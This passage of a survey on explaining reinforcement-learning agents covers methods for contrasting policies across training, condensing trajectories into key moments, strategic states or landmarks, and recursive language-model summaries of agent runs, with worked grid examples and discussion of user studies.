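| 70% | 0.082 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.368 | Yes |
| 100% | 0.693 | Yes |

The penalty is necessary because a split can never lower the divergence, so without one the best abstraction would keep every state separate. The full objective, with n time windows, is to maximise

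JSD − α(m − 1) − β(n − 1)

Bewley and colleagues set α to 0.05 and β to 0.01. For two equally weighted policies, every split must add more than 0.05 to a total that can't exceed 0.69, so the method can make at most 13 splits, however complicated the policies are. With more policies, the limit is higher. The theory doesn't determine α, so it works as a setting for the level of detail, as ε does in an abstract policy graph.

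### Splitting the states

The algorithm starts with one box that covers the whole state space. It tries cutting the box at many points along each dimension and makes the cut that raises the divergence most. It repeats this with all the resulting boxes until no cut would raise the divergence by more than α. Every abstract state is therefore a box with a simple description, such as "x between 2 and 5, and y above 7". Lowering α only adds cuts, so each finer level subdivides the boxes of the coarser one.

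Like APG Gen, this procedure is greedy. It always takes the best next cut, so it can miss differences that only show after two cuts, as APG Gen did with the two switches. Suppose two robots patrol three rooms, A, B and C, and change rooms at every step. One goes round in the order A, B, C and the other in the order A, C, B. When all three rooms are separate, the robots share no transitions and the divergence is log 2. But the first cut can only separate one room from the other two, for example A from B and C. Each robot then spends a third of its steps going from A to the pair, a third moving within the pair, and a third going back to A. The two distributions are identical, so the cut gains nothing. The same is true of any other first cut between rooms, so the algorithm stops with one abstract state, which does not show that the robots go in opposite directions.

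### Splitting the training run

If the agent updates its policy after every episode, each policy has only one episode of data. The second stage of the algorithm therefore pools neighbouring episodes into time windows. It keeps the boxes from the first stage, starts with one window for the whole of training, and repeatedly makes the best cut between episodes until no cut gains more than β or the windows would become too short.

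The gain from cutting a window w into w₁ and w₂ has a simple form:

gain = ρ_w × JSD(J_w₁, J_w₂)

Here ρ_w is the window's share of the total weight, and the divergence uses the relative weights of the two parts. A large change in a short period can therefore count as little as a small change in a long one. With β at 0.01, a window with less than about 1.4% of the total weight is never worth cutting, even if the agent's behaviour changes completely halfway through it.

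In the experiments, each episode was weighted in proportion to its number of steps. A maze episode that runs to the 200-step limit counts four times as much as one that reaches the goal in 50. Episodes get shorter as the agent improves, so the method is less sensitive to improvements late in training.

Each window has a single set of transition probabilities, as if behaviour stayed constant within the window and changed suddenly at its boundary. This fits some training runs, such as those in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), where agents keep an intermediate policy for a long time and then move relatively quickly to the next. For smoother changes, Bewley and colleagues suggest windows with gradual boundaries, although they expect these to be harder to interpret.

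### An agent learning a maze

In the maze, the agent moves a marker around a 10 × 10 square. It receives a reward of +100 for reaching the goal in the top right and −100 for entering the penalty area below it. Two horizontal walls, at y = 3 and y = 7, partly block the way. The agent trained for 750 episodes, and the method reduced its history to 12 abstract states and 10 time windows.

The algorithm made its first cut at y = 3 and its third at y = 7, exactly on the walls, although it had no information about them. Bewley and colleagues conclude that the agent's changing ability to get past the walls is a major source of the differences between policies. One of the smaller boxes covers a junction at the upper wall where the agent has to learn a sharp right turn.

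But the walls might have appeared in the partition even without learning. The first stage treated the 750 episodes as 750 different policies, and the marker did not always start in the same place. An agent that never learned to pass a wall would stay below it in some episodes and above it in others. Those episodes would differ as much as the two policies in the divided room, so the algorithm would cut at the wall. Running it on many episodes of one fixed policy would show how much of the partition comes from learning, but the paper doesn't include this test for the maze. The problem should affect the time windows less, because each contains at least 25 episodes and differences in starting position should largely average out.

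Each window of training has its own transition graph. The last graph has fewer edges than the third, and more of them lead towards the goal. Moves into corners and dead ends are also rarer. In the last window, the agent is in the bottom left corner only if it starts there, whereas in two separate periods earlier in training it often failed to get out.

The agent's behaviour at the upper wall junction changes in a similar way. The turn past the wall eventually becomes the most common move from that box, but in the sixth window the agent briefly makes a different move more often, which leaves it stuck below the wall. A graph of the finished policy would not show this setback. The learning curve, which plots reward over time, might show a dip, but it would not show where in the maze the agent was going wrong.

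### An agent learning to land

In LunarLander, the agent fires two engines to land a craft between two flags. Eight numbers describe the state: the craft's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle, how fast it is turning, and whether each leg touches the ground. Bewley and colleagues had the agent act at random for 250 episodes, then let it learn for another 250.

The method found 12 abstract states and 6 windows. All five boundaries between windows fall in the learning phase, before the reward settles at about 150. This is a good check on the second stage, because behaviour in the first 250 episodes is random and does not change, so there should be no boundaries there.

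Eight of the eleven cuts in the state space concern horizontal position or velocity. Bewley and colleagues explain that vertical motion stays much the same throughout training because gravity largely determines it. The exceptions include the cuts that mark off two low boxes near the centre, where the craft lands correctly.

The graphs show how the approach from the left developed. At first the craft often tilted too far and drifted out to the left. Later it drifted more slowly, and for a short time the agent almost stopped approaching from that side. It finally settled on curved approaches that end in the left landing box. The researchers say the method extracts this insight automatically, avoiding a laborious review of the training history. The algorithm supplies the boxes, windows and probabilities, but the researchers labelled the boxes themselves and used six graphs to work out how the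 behaviour changed, much as Zahavy and colleagues had done with their Atari maps.

### Prototype episodes

Bewley and colleagues illustrate each window's graph with a prototype episode. They take the log of the probability that the graph assigns to each transition, average these values over each episode, and choose the episode with the highest average. In LunarLander, the prototypes supported the interpretation of the graphs.

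The most probable episode isn't always a typical one. Suppose that episodes last 200 steps and start in box A, which the agent leaves with probability 0.01 at each step. An episode that never leaves A has an average log probability of log 0.99 per step, or about −0.01. An episode that leaves A includes a step with log probability log 0.01, or −4.6, which lowers the average over 200 steps by 0.023. The prototype will therefore be an episode that never leaves A, although this happens only 13% of the time. Choosing an episode with an average close to the window's usual value would avoid this.

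The same probabilities can show which stage of training an episode most resembles. In one early episode that ended in a crash, a single transition at step 48 ruled out windows 3, 4 and 5, because the agent never made that transition in those windows. The crash ruled out window 6, because no episode in that window ended in that box. This left windows 1 and 2, and the episode did come from window 1.

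In a successful landing from window 6, window 2 was the most probable window until the craft touched down at step 164. If it had kept hovering, the episode would still have fitted window 2 and not window 6, so touching down rather than hovering is a specific difference between the two stages. But both episodes were part of the data used to build the graphs, so their own window could never be ruled out. A new episode's true window could be wrongly ruled out if the episode contained a move that happened to be missing from the recorded data.

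### What the method leaves out

The algorithm is designed to leave out behaviour that never changes. If a cleaning robot drives over a sleeping cat's tail throughout training, the algorithm finds no contrast there and may merge the area around the cat into a large box. A supervisor therefore also needs a graph of the final policy alone, such as an abstract policy graph. Bewley and colleagues propose giving the algorithm some regions in advance, such as goals and penalty areas, which would help with known dangers.

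Boxes are also easier to read when each dimension of the state space has a clear meaning, as in the maze and the lander. If the agent sees only pixels, a reader learns very little from a cut on the brightness of one pixel. Even in two dimensions, a diagonal boundary requires many small boxes arranged like a staircase.

The 2022 paper includes no user tests. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, develops the method further but still lists thorough user evaluations and more scalable and optimal ways of building the trees among future work.

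The graphs also can't explain why the agent changed. They may show roughly when it began turning past the wall, but not what in its experience taught it to. Other methods look for the cause in the learning process. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) tracks the value estimates of agents trained for cyber security, the errors in those estimates, and the experiences replayed most in training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) looks for the training records that made an agent more likely to take a certain action in a certain state. Early in training, the most influential records link the action to a good or bad outcome, whatever the state. Later, they come from states similar to the one being explained.

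### Changes in a language-model agent

States are hard to divide into boxes when the agent is a language model and each episode is a long text. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied records from two training runs, of 25 batches each, of a model learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. Instead of boxes, they used sparse autoencoders, which turn a language model's activations into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they often match recognisable concepts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used sparse autoencoders to follow changes during training.

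Yan and colleagues used an existing autoencoder made for a different language model, so like Bewley and colleagues they needed only records of the agent's behaviour. They looked for features that became more common or rarer during training, and used a language model to group similar features. One group showed the agent increasingly presenting itself as Napoleon, with a sharp rise at batch 13. Another feature showed it sending duplicate messages, which is unsurprising because each message earned a small reward. But the agent also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

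One of the two runs failed to improve. Their rewards were similar until batch 9, but from batch 6 onwards a simple classifier using 20 features could distinguish their episodes. The signal came from a single feature, the correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game, which the failing agent never learned. Such a classifier could give an early warning, but with only two runs we can't tell how often it would raise a false alarm, since it might also separate two successful runs whose agents had picked up different habits.

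Grouping the features made them more informative. Yan and colleagues showed language models pairs of short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came first. Giving the models a description of the change significantly improved their answers for 26 of 29 groups, but for only 9 of 20 single features.

People found the task harder. In a study with 32 participants, the description "dividing the map into spheres of influence" raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. Each description received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are uncertain. A second set of descriptions came from language-model summaries of whole games. Three experts had rated these the most helpful, but only one of those tested improved people's accuracy.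 These descriptions often concerned strategy over a whole game, so testing them on short excerpts put them at a disadvantage.

### Do people benefit from seeing the differences?

People can also compare policies by seeing what each one does. *I Don't Think So* (2021) picks out moments when two agents would act differently, and reports that people told the agents apart better this way than from a separate summary of each. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tests whether seeing differences helps people notice that an update has made an agent worse.

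The analysis covers 280 participants, who watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small grid. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves, and the system then proposed a new policy from a set trained in advance. The new policy was sometimes worse than the old one, and participants had been told this could happen. One group saw the two policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections. A second group saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most, and a third saw them on a random board. A fourth group saw only a notice that the agent had changed.

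When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, participants in the largest-difference group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the original board. The original board was better for judging the agent on that board alone. When the update had improved the agent there, participants who saw the original board were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the largest-difference group.

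The two groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 4.98 for the original board and 4.90 for the largest difference. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a comparison helps people, as the expert ratings in the Diplomacy study also suggest.

These results support looking for contrasts, but Solomon and colleagues chose the board by the difference in score, so it also showed which policy did better there. The divergence that Bewley and colleagues maximise ignores reward. If the transitions differed equally, it would be as high for a change from one safe route to another as for a change from a safe route to one through lava. Bewley and colleagues suggest adding actions and rewards to the state, which would help a reader tell the two changes apart.

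## Reducing trajectories to a few important moments

Viewers still have to watch a prototype episode from beginning to end. Amir and Amir (2018) point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* that a recording of a self-driving car may include an hour in a traffic jam, and that viewers may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. Shortening a run requires a rule for what to keep, and four methods use quite different rules. One keeps the moments when the choice of action matters most, another keeps a typical picture from each stage, a third keeps the states that the policy tends to pass through, and the last keeps the facts that become true in every successful run.

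### Two rooms, a key and a door

A small grid shows how the rules differ. Two rooms of nine cells each lie on either side of a wall (#).

```
K . . # . . G
. . . D . . .
S . . # . . .
```

The agent starts at S, picks up the key by entering K, and can pass through the door D only with the key. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal G, which ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent always takes a shortest route of ten moves: two to the key, four to the door and four to the goal. When two moves are equally good, it chooses between them with equal probability, so its runs differ between the key and the door and in the right-hand room.

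### Moments when the choice matters

HIGHLIGHTS scores each state by the difference between the agent's best and worst options:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The Q-values here assume that the agent follows its own policy after action a. In Amir and Amir's example, a motorway exit gets a higher score than a turn in a city, because missing the exit causes a long delay, while using the next city turn instead would take about as long.

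The algorithm simulates the agent and keeps the highest-scoring states in a summary of fixed size. When the summary is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. Each state comes with a clip of what happened before and after it. In the experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games, with a minimum gap between clips to prevent overlaps.

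In the grid, an agent n moves from the goal can expect a return of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ from its best action. Its worst action usually takes it one cell further away, which adds two moves, so the importance is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, or 0.19 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

| Moment | Moves left | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0.074 |
| In the corner, having just picked up the key | 8 | 0.048 |
| In front of the door | 5 | 0.125 |
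| In the doorway | 4 | 0.139 |
| Next to the goal | 1 | 0.190 |

A summary with room for only one short clip will show the agent next to the goal. The moment after picking up the key has the lowest score in the run. In that corner, two moves lead towards the door and the other two only bump into a wall, so a mistake wastes one move. Even the step onto the key scores just 0.082, because an agent that misses the key can go back for it. The formula measures how much is lost by a single wrong move, which can be little even when the task is impossible without the right one.

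A summary can also fill up with near-identical moments. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the diversity variant, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary if no similar state has a higher score.

The result depends on how the user measures similarity. Suppose the grid summary has room for two clips, with no minimum gap between them. If similarity depends only on position, both clips end up in the right-hand room, because each state on the way there is slightly more important than the one before it and replaces it. If holding the key counts as a large difference, one clip will show the step onto the key, the most important moment before the agent has it.

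### Choosing between Pacman players

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pacman agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people on Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the agent they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, summaries of random moments, and summaries of the opening moments of play.

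HIGHLIGHTS multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 12 compared with the opening moments, and by 2.4 compared with random ones. An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 70%. The advantage over random moments was significant only for the middle pair, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. The opening moments were particularly misleading for the easiest pair, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

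In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random moments for all three pairs of agents. The diversity variant improved on the original only for the hardest pair, with an odds ratio of 4.2. Participants often explained that they had seen a ghost catch the weaker agent. That clip led them to the right answer, but one capture is weak evidence of how often an agent gets caught. Amir and Amir want future summaries to show how likely each situation is, so that people don't give too much weight to single events.

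People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people most with the middle pair, but it made them no more confident about that choice than random moments did. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

These experiments show that clips can help people pick the better player in one video game. They didn't test whether people could predict what either agent would do next. *I Don't Think So* adds that two agents of very different ability may rate the same states as important and act alike in them, and their HIGHLIGHTS summaries will then look similar.

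The formula also has technical limits. When there are many possible actions, the worst may be one no agent would consider, in which case the gap between the values of the best and worst actions is a poor measure of importance. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), researchers define importance differently from one environment to another. The scores also come from the agent's Q-values, so a badly trained agent may give low scores to situations that a supervisor needs to see.

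### Runs drawn as storylines

A method that needs only pictures doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) want people without training in reinforcement learning to understand an agent by following the main stages of its run. The dissertation *Model-agnostic Trajectory Abstraction and Visualization Method for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of pilots assessing a drone, who know a lot about flying but can't use tools made for machine-learning experts. Takagi, Tabalba and Leigh also had such domain experts in mind in an earlier workshop paper, *State trajectory abstraction and visualization method for explainability in reinforcement learning*.

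The method has three steps:

1. A neural network called a β-VAE (a variational autoencoder) compresses each frame to a short list of numbers, z, from which it can approximately redraw the frame. Frames that look alike get similar values of z.
2. ST-DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm for data with positions and times, looks for places where more than a set number of frames lie close together in both z and time.
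3. The network takes the median z of each cluster and turns it back into a picture. The interface connects the pictures in chronological order.

Users see the runs on a map as branching paths, with similar pictures close together. A slider shows the pictures of one run from left to right.

In the grid, a run has eleven frames, counting the start. The key is in place in the first two, the key is gone but the door is closed in the next four, and the door is open in the last five. If the network gives these differences more weight than the agent's position, and the time limit is long enough, each stage can form a cluster. The storyline then has three pictures, one from somewhere in the middle of each stage. The moments when the agent takes the key and opens the door fall between these pictures. If a cluster needs more than two frames, the first stage can't form one, and the storyline begins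 with the agent already holding the key.

The β-VAE also learns mainly to reconstruct the whole frame, and a few pixels make little difference to the reconstruction. It could therefore overlook a detail that changes what the agent should do, such as the diver indicator in Seaquest.

Takagi and colleagues tested the interface in a pilot study with nine people from computer science who were not experts in reinforcement learning. The participants watched an animation of an Atari game and had to find the matching run among six, each from an agent trained with a different algorithm. They did this for five games, once with the abstracted runs and once with full animations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats in any game.

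Takagi and colleagues describe the two displays as comparable, but nine people are too few to establish that. With the statistical test they used, even a difference between 8 and 4 correct answers out of 9 would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.13).

The comments are more informative. Most participants found the interface useful, and they used the slider more than the map. One person liked comparing frames without waiting for an animation to repeat. Another found the abstracted runs hard to get used to because "many frames were omitted", and said, "You have to make a mental leap" to see how the clusters represent the game. A third saw no purpose in the map and skimmed the pictures for ones that matched the animation, which is a sensible way to do the task but requires no understanding of the agent's strategy.

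### States on the way out

In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) look for the agent's intermediate goals. They divide the states into groups called meta-states and pick out a few strategic states in each, which the policy tends to pass through on its way to another group. When there are too many states to consider at once, they use only those within a fixed number of moves of the current one. The explanation is then local, covering what the agent is about to do from its current state.

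For every pair of states, the method finds the path that the policy is most likely to follow from one to the other. C(s, Φ) is the number of these paths that lead out of meta-state Φ from some other state in it and pass through s. The method forms the groups by minimising

Σ [ (distance from s to the centre of its group)² − η C(s, Φ) ]

Distance here reflects how well the policy connects the states, not how similar they look. The second term tends to put a state into a group if many of that group's ways out go through it. Within each group, the strategic states g₁, g₂, … are those that maximise

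Σᵢ C(gᵢ, Φ) − λ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ max( L(gᵢ, gⱼ), L(gⱼ, gᵢ) )

L is the probability of the most likely path between two strategic states. The penalty makes the method less likely to pick two states that usually follow one another. The method adds strategic states one at a time, choosing the best next one each time. In the group that contains the goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

The agent in the grid can visit 15 different states, counting the same cell with and without the key as two. Suppose these states form two groups, with nine on the left, including the door, and six on the right. All paths from the other eight states on the left to the six on the right go through the door, so its count is 8 × 6 = 48. The count is 42 for the cell in front of the door and only 12 for the key, because two states come before the key.

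The door is therefore the first strategic state. With λ at 1, the second is the cell in front of it, which gives a reader almost no new information. With three groups (before the key, between the key and the door, and after the door), the strategic states are the key, the door and the goal. Whether the key appears thus depends on the number of groups, which Luss and colleagues chose according to what people could understand.

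The method was tested on four small games. In Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid, the groups matched the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states were the doorways. In Door-Key, which is similar to the two-room example but larger, the search was limited to six moves. The strategic states showed one agent looking for the key and then getting it. A second agent, trained with the door unlocked, looked for the door and went through it. When the agent can't reach the key within six moves, the reader only sees it turn towards the key and move closer.

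The user study used a small Pacman game with one ghost and two agents. The "eat" agent earned rewards for eating food and the "hunt" agent for catching the ghost. Participants saw an explanation and answered "eat", "hunt" or "unclear". They answered ten questions with strategic states and ten with Viper-D, a visual display of rules from a decision tree that predicts the agent's actions. After the researchers removed five likely duplicates, 32 responses remained.

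People identified the goal significantly more accurately with strategic states (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of those explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% for the decision tree. This is more direct evidence about strategy than the choice between Pacman players, although participants knew in advance that there were only two possible goals. The study didn't include highlight clips, so it doesn't show whether strategic states are better than those.

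The explanations were fairly stable in this game. Removing three pieces of food from the starting board moved Pacman's position in the main strategic state by 0.63 cells on average. Varying the search limit from three to six moves shifted it by 0.70 to 1.29 cells. A shift of one cell is small on a 10 × 7 board, but it could put Pacman on the other side of a junction.

### Facts that every run makes true

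A strategic state lies on many of the likely paths, but a landmark must occur on all of them. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) describes each state by a list of facts, such as "at the airport" or "has a ticket". A fact is a policy landmark if it becomes true in every run that takes the agent from its starting state to the goal under its policy. It is a model landmark if it becomes true on every route to the goal, whatever the policy. Every model landmark is therefore also a policy landmark, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if a traveller's policy always involves a taxi but a bus also goes to the airport, "in a taxi" is a policy landmark but not a model landmark.

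The summary also includes the order of the landmarks where that order is fixed. In a travel example, a plan with many branches reduces to a train station, a shuttle station, the airport, gate 10 and boarding the plane. A user can then ask what would happen if they avoided the shuttle.

The method finds landmarks without checking every run by turning the policy into a simpler planning problem. Each state the agent can reach becomes an action that requires the facts of that state and adds every new fact that could follow. Once a fact becomes true, it stays true, which makes the problem easier to solve. An existing planning algorithm then finds the facts that every solution needs. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that everything found this way is a policy landmark, although the method can miss some. It can find them all by using a larger version of the planning problem.

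In the grid, every run passes through the cell above the start, the key, the cell in front of the door, the door, the cell behind it and the goal. The cell above the start is only a policy landmark, since the agent could have gone another way. It is useless to a reader, and appears only because every shortest route passes through it. If the agent always broke ties between routes the same way, every cell on its route would be a landmark and the summary would be the whole run. For nearly deterministic tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the model landmarks and adding policy landmarks only on request.

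Their benchmark results show how much the summaries shorten a policy when outcomes depend more on chance. The figures are averages over four or five problems in each domain and exclude facts about the start and the goal.

| Domain | Model landmarks | Policy landmarks | States the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 0 | 6.25 | 3,973 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5.2 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
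| Tireworld | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Elevator | 4 | 7 | 13.2 |

In Exploding Blocksworld, stacking a block may blow up what is underneath. For a problem with ten blocks and 362 reachable states, the landmarks showed the order in which the policy would achieve the five parts of the goal. But landmarks by definition exclude anything that happens in only some runs, including how the agent copes when a block explodes. A landmark can also combine alternatives, such as "at the north gate or at the south gate", which would include some of the differences between runs, but the tests used only single facts.

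A user who wants more detail can ask for the landmarks between two existing ones, since the same method works from any starting state. The original landmarks remain in place. Because runs can also differ in strategy, *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) first groups them by strategy and then finds landmarks for each group.

To test whether people think of plans in terms of landmarks, Sreedharan and colleagues described a travel plan or a parcel delivery to 60 people and asked them to choose four of 13 facts as sub-goals for a summary. They kept the answers of the 41 people who understood the plan. Of the 164 choices, 125 (76%) were landmarks. Random choices would have given 46% in the travel task and 38% in the delivery task. People do seem to choose landmarks when they summarise a plan, but the study didn't test whether reading a list of landmarks helps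 them understand an agent.

### Where the rules disagree

Suppose we add a trap in the bottom right corner of the left-hand room, directly below the cell in front of the door. Entering the trap gives a reward of −1 and ends the run. The agent's policy avoids the trap, so its routes do not change. But in the cell in front of the door, the best action is worth 0.656 and the worst is now worth −1, so the cell's importance rises from 0.125 to 1.656.

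| Rule | Kept without the trap | Kept with the trap |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS, one clip | Next to the goal | In front of the door |
| Clustered frames | One typical picture from each of three stages | The same |
| Strategic states, three groups | Key, door, goal | The same |
| Policy landmarks | Cell above the start, key, cell in front of the door, door, cell behind it, goal | The same |

Only HIGHLIGHTS selects moments based on the danger. The landmarks include the cell in front of the door with or without the trap, because every run passes through it. If the agent had never learned about the trap, HIGHLIGHTS would miss it too. The agent's estimate for stepping down would still be about 0.53, the importance would stay at 0.125, and the clip would again show the goal.

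Luss and colleagues found a similar contrast when they applied the HIGHLIGHTS formula to their Pacman agents. It selected moments right beside the power pill for the "eat" agent, which lost reward for eating one, and moments close to the ghost for the "hunt" agent. A mistake in these places would have serious consequences, but the agent is not trying to reach them. They are useful to a supervisor who wants to know what could go wrong, while strategic states or landmarks better show what the agent is trying to do.

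### Strategic states and bottlenecks

Researchers who want agents to learn faster also look for bottleneck states, such as doorways, which many routes through an environment pass through, and train options that lead to them. An agent moving at random may take a long time to leave a room, so an option for reaching the door helps it explore. As Luss and colleagues explain, these methods find bottlenecks from random walks, without using a finished policy, whereas strategic states come from the policy's own paths.

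With one door, the two ideas identify the same state. Suppose the wall has a second door that the agent never uses. Random walks go through both doors, so both are bottlenecks, but only the door the agent uses is a strategic state. Neither door is a model landmark, because each can be avoided, but the one the agent uses is a policy landmark. A summary made from bottlenecks would describe the building to a supervisor, including a door that plays no part in the agent's behaviour.

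The Four Rooms result can't show this difference well, because any agent that changes rooms has to use a doorway. The Pacman agents, which share a maze, show it better. The "eat" agent's strategic states show it collecting food and ignoring the pill. The "hunt" agent's strategic states show it chasing the ghost after eating the pill, or moving away from the pill while the ghost is near it.

### Guessing the strategy

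Clips and selected states show what the agent does, but the viewer has to infer the plan that connects them. A common objection is that the viewer may infer the wrong plan. For example, the clip of the agent next to the goal doesn't show that the agent needs a key.

Some evidence supports the objection. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which extends HIGHLIGHTS with other reasons for choosing a clip, reports that users sometimes failed to see which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to show. This is a particular problem when the agent's behaviour changes quickly. In the study by Amir and Amir, some participants judged an agent by how much of the board it had cleared. One approved of an agent because "He went the way I would have," in effect filling the gaps with their own plan. Saulières cites research showing that how well people reconstruct a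 policy from a summary depends on how they generalise from examples and whether the program that chose the examples assumed they would generalise that way.

People in the "eat or hunt" study worked out the agent's goal from a few selected states. But they had only two goals to choose from, and they saw each state with others from the same group, so they could see what changed on the way to it. Landmarks leave less to guess because they are facts in a fixed order, such as "has the key" before "door open", but they don't show why the agent needs the key. Written summaries can state the strategy directly. In a large study by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), *From Actions to Words*, 75.5% of participants preferred them to demonstrations.

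## Summarising many trajectories in text, layer by layer

The written summaries in that study came from SySLLM (Synthesized Summary using LLMs), a method by Admoni and colleagues built around a large language model. SySLLM describes patterns across dozens of runs, such as a tendency to turn towards the nearest key, whereas a highlight clip shows one event. If the record of those runs is too long for the language model to read at once, SySLLM summarises it in pieces and then summarises the summaries. People now use this recursive summarising to monitor language-model agents, whose records are much longer.

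### From recorded steps to a paragraph

SySLLM uses two programs called captioners to describe each step in words. One turns the observation into a sentence, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", and the other turns the action into a phrase, such as "move forward". SySLLM stores these captions in order in a text buffer, together with the reward so far and the episode number. It then gives the buffer and a set of instructions to the language model, which has no access to the game or the agent's network.

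Admoni and colleagues wrote the captioners by hand as fixed rules, and had to extend them for a second kind of game. These rules limit what an explanation can contain, as the choice of predicates does in CAPS. If the captions for a driving game left out brake lights, no summary could explain why the agent slows down behind other cars. In a simulation, the captioner can read the true state. For a robot with a camera, Admoni and colleagues suggest using models that describe images, but any mistakes these models made would enter the buffer as facts.

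The instructions given to the language model also matter. An earlier version of the paper, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), includes them in full. The model must report recurring behaviour, success rates and numbers of steps, and work out the agent's field of vision, "considering it may not see the entire grid but only a part of it".

The same paper prints a sample summary for an agent in Unlock, a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. This agent had a wider view than another trained for comparison, which saw only 3 × 3 cells. Yet the summary attributes "a limited perception range" to the agent with the wider view and recommends a wider field of vision. The hint in the instructions may have led to this error. The summary also refers to 70 episodes, although the buffer contained 50. The 70 probably came from the instructions, where it is the maximum length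 of an episode.

Other parts of the summary are consistent with the results. It puts successful episodes at about 15 to 25 steps. The agent succeeded 93% of the time, its episodes averaged 20.25 steps, and failed episodes run to the limit of 70, so successful episodes must have averaged about (20.25 − 0.07 × 70) / 0.93 = 16.5 steps.

### Summaries of summaries

A language model's context, the text it can process at once, is limited to a certain number of tokens (words or parts of words). If the buffer fits in the context, SySLLM summarises it in one pass. Otherwise, it splits the buffer into pieces that fit, summarises each piece, joins the summaries and repeats the process on the combined text.

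Suppose the context holds 10,000 tokens and every summary has 500. Each layer then makes the text 20 times shorter.

| Tokens in the buffer | Summaries written at each layer | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 20, then 1 | 2 |
| 4,000,000 | 400, then 20, then 1 | 3 |

The number of layers therefore depends on the length of the buffer, not on the structure of the behaviour. Recording the same agent for 20 times as long adds a layer. Longer captions can also add one, and using a language model with a larger context can remove one.

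In the Unlock experiment, an agent acting at random always reached the 70-step limit, so its 50 episodes came to 3,500 steps, which the 2025 version summarised in one pass. Admoni and colleagues introduced the recursion for Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, although five episodes of their trained agent came to only about 1,200 steps. They give episode length as the reason, but the captions must matter more, because each one lists the agent's inventory, the surrounding map and other details.

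Breaks between pieces can also fall in awkward places, because the algorithm requires only that each piece fit the context. For example, a break may separate picking up a key from opening the door. One summary would then describe an agent that fetches a key and doesn't use it, and the next an agent that opens a door with a key it already had. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) avoids arbitrary breaks by basing its layers on the structure of the political debate, because arbitrary pieces in earlier work had failed to reduce positional bias, the tendency of a summary to favour some parts of a text because of where they appear.

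Statistics can also go wrong between layers. Suppose the agent succeeds in 9 of the 10 episodes in one piece and 20 of the 40 in another. If the summaries give only 90% and 50%, the next layer can't recover the true rate of 58%, and a simple average gives 70%. An ordinary program could avoid the problem by counting the successes in the buffer.

Uncommon behaviour can disappear from the top layer. If an agent does something odd once in each of 20 pieces, the behaviour may seem too minor to mention in any of the 20 summaries, and the top layer will then omit it even though it happened 20 times.

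SySLLM returns only the top summary, but the summaries of the pieces could serve as a more detailed level for readers who want one. Each upper summary covers whole pieces from the layer below, though its claims needn't follow from those in the lower summaries.

### Choosing between candidates

A language model that samples its words at random writes a different summary each time, so SySLLM generates several candidates. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then ranks the candidates by their distance from the average embedding and keeps the one in the middle of the ranking. The 2025 version kept the fifth closest of ten.

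With four candidates, the rule selects the second closest to the average. Suppose their embeddings lie on a line at 0, 2, 3 and 7. The average is 3 and the distances are 3, 1, 0 and 4, so SySLLM keeps the candidate at 2, even though another lies at the average itself. Admoni and colleagues chose this rule because they had found that summaries near the average tend to be general, while those far from it include more details about particular situations. The recursive version repeats the selection for every piece. With ten candidates per piece, the 200,000-token buffer in the table would require 210 summaries to produce one.

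Distance from the average measures how typical a candidate is, not whether it is true. If all ten candidates wrongly say the agent has a limited view, one of them will still become the summary. If only one candidate mentions a real weakness, that may move it away from the average and make the rule less likely to select it.

### Comparison with experts

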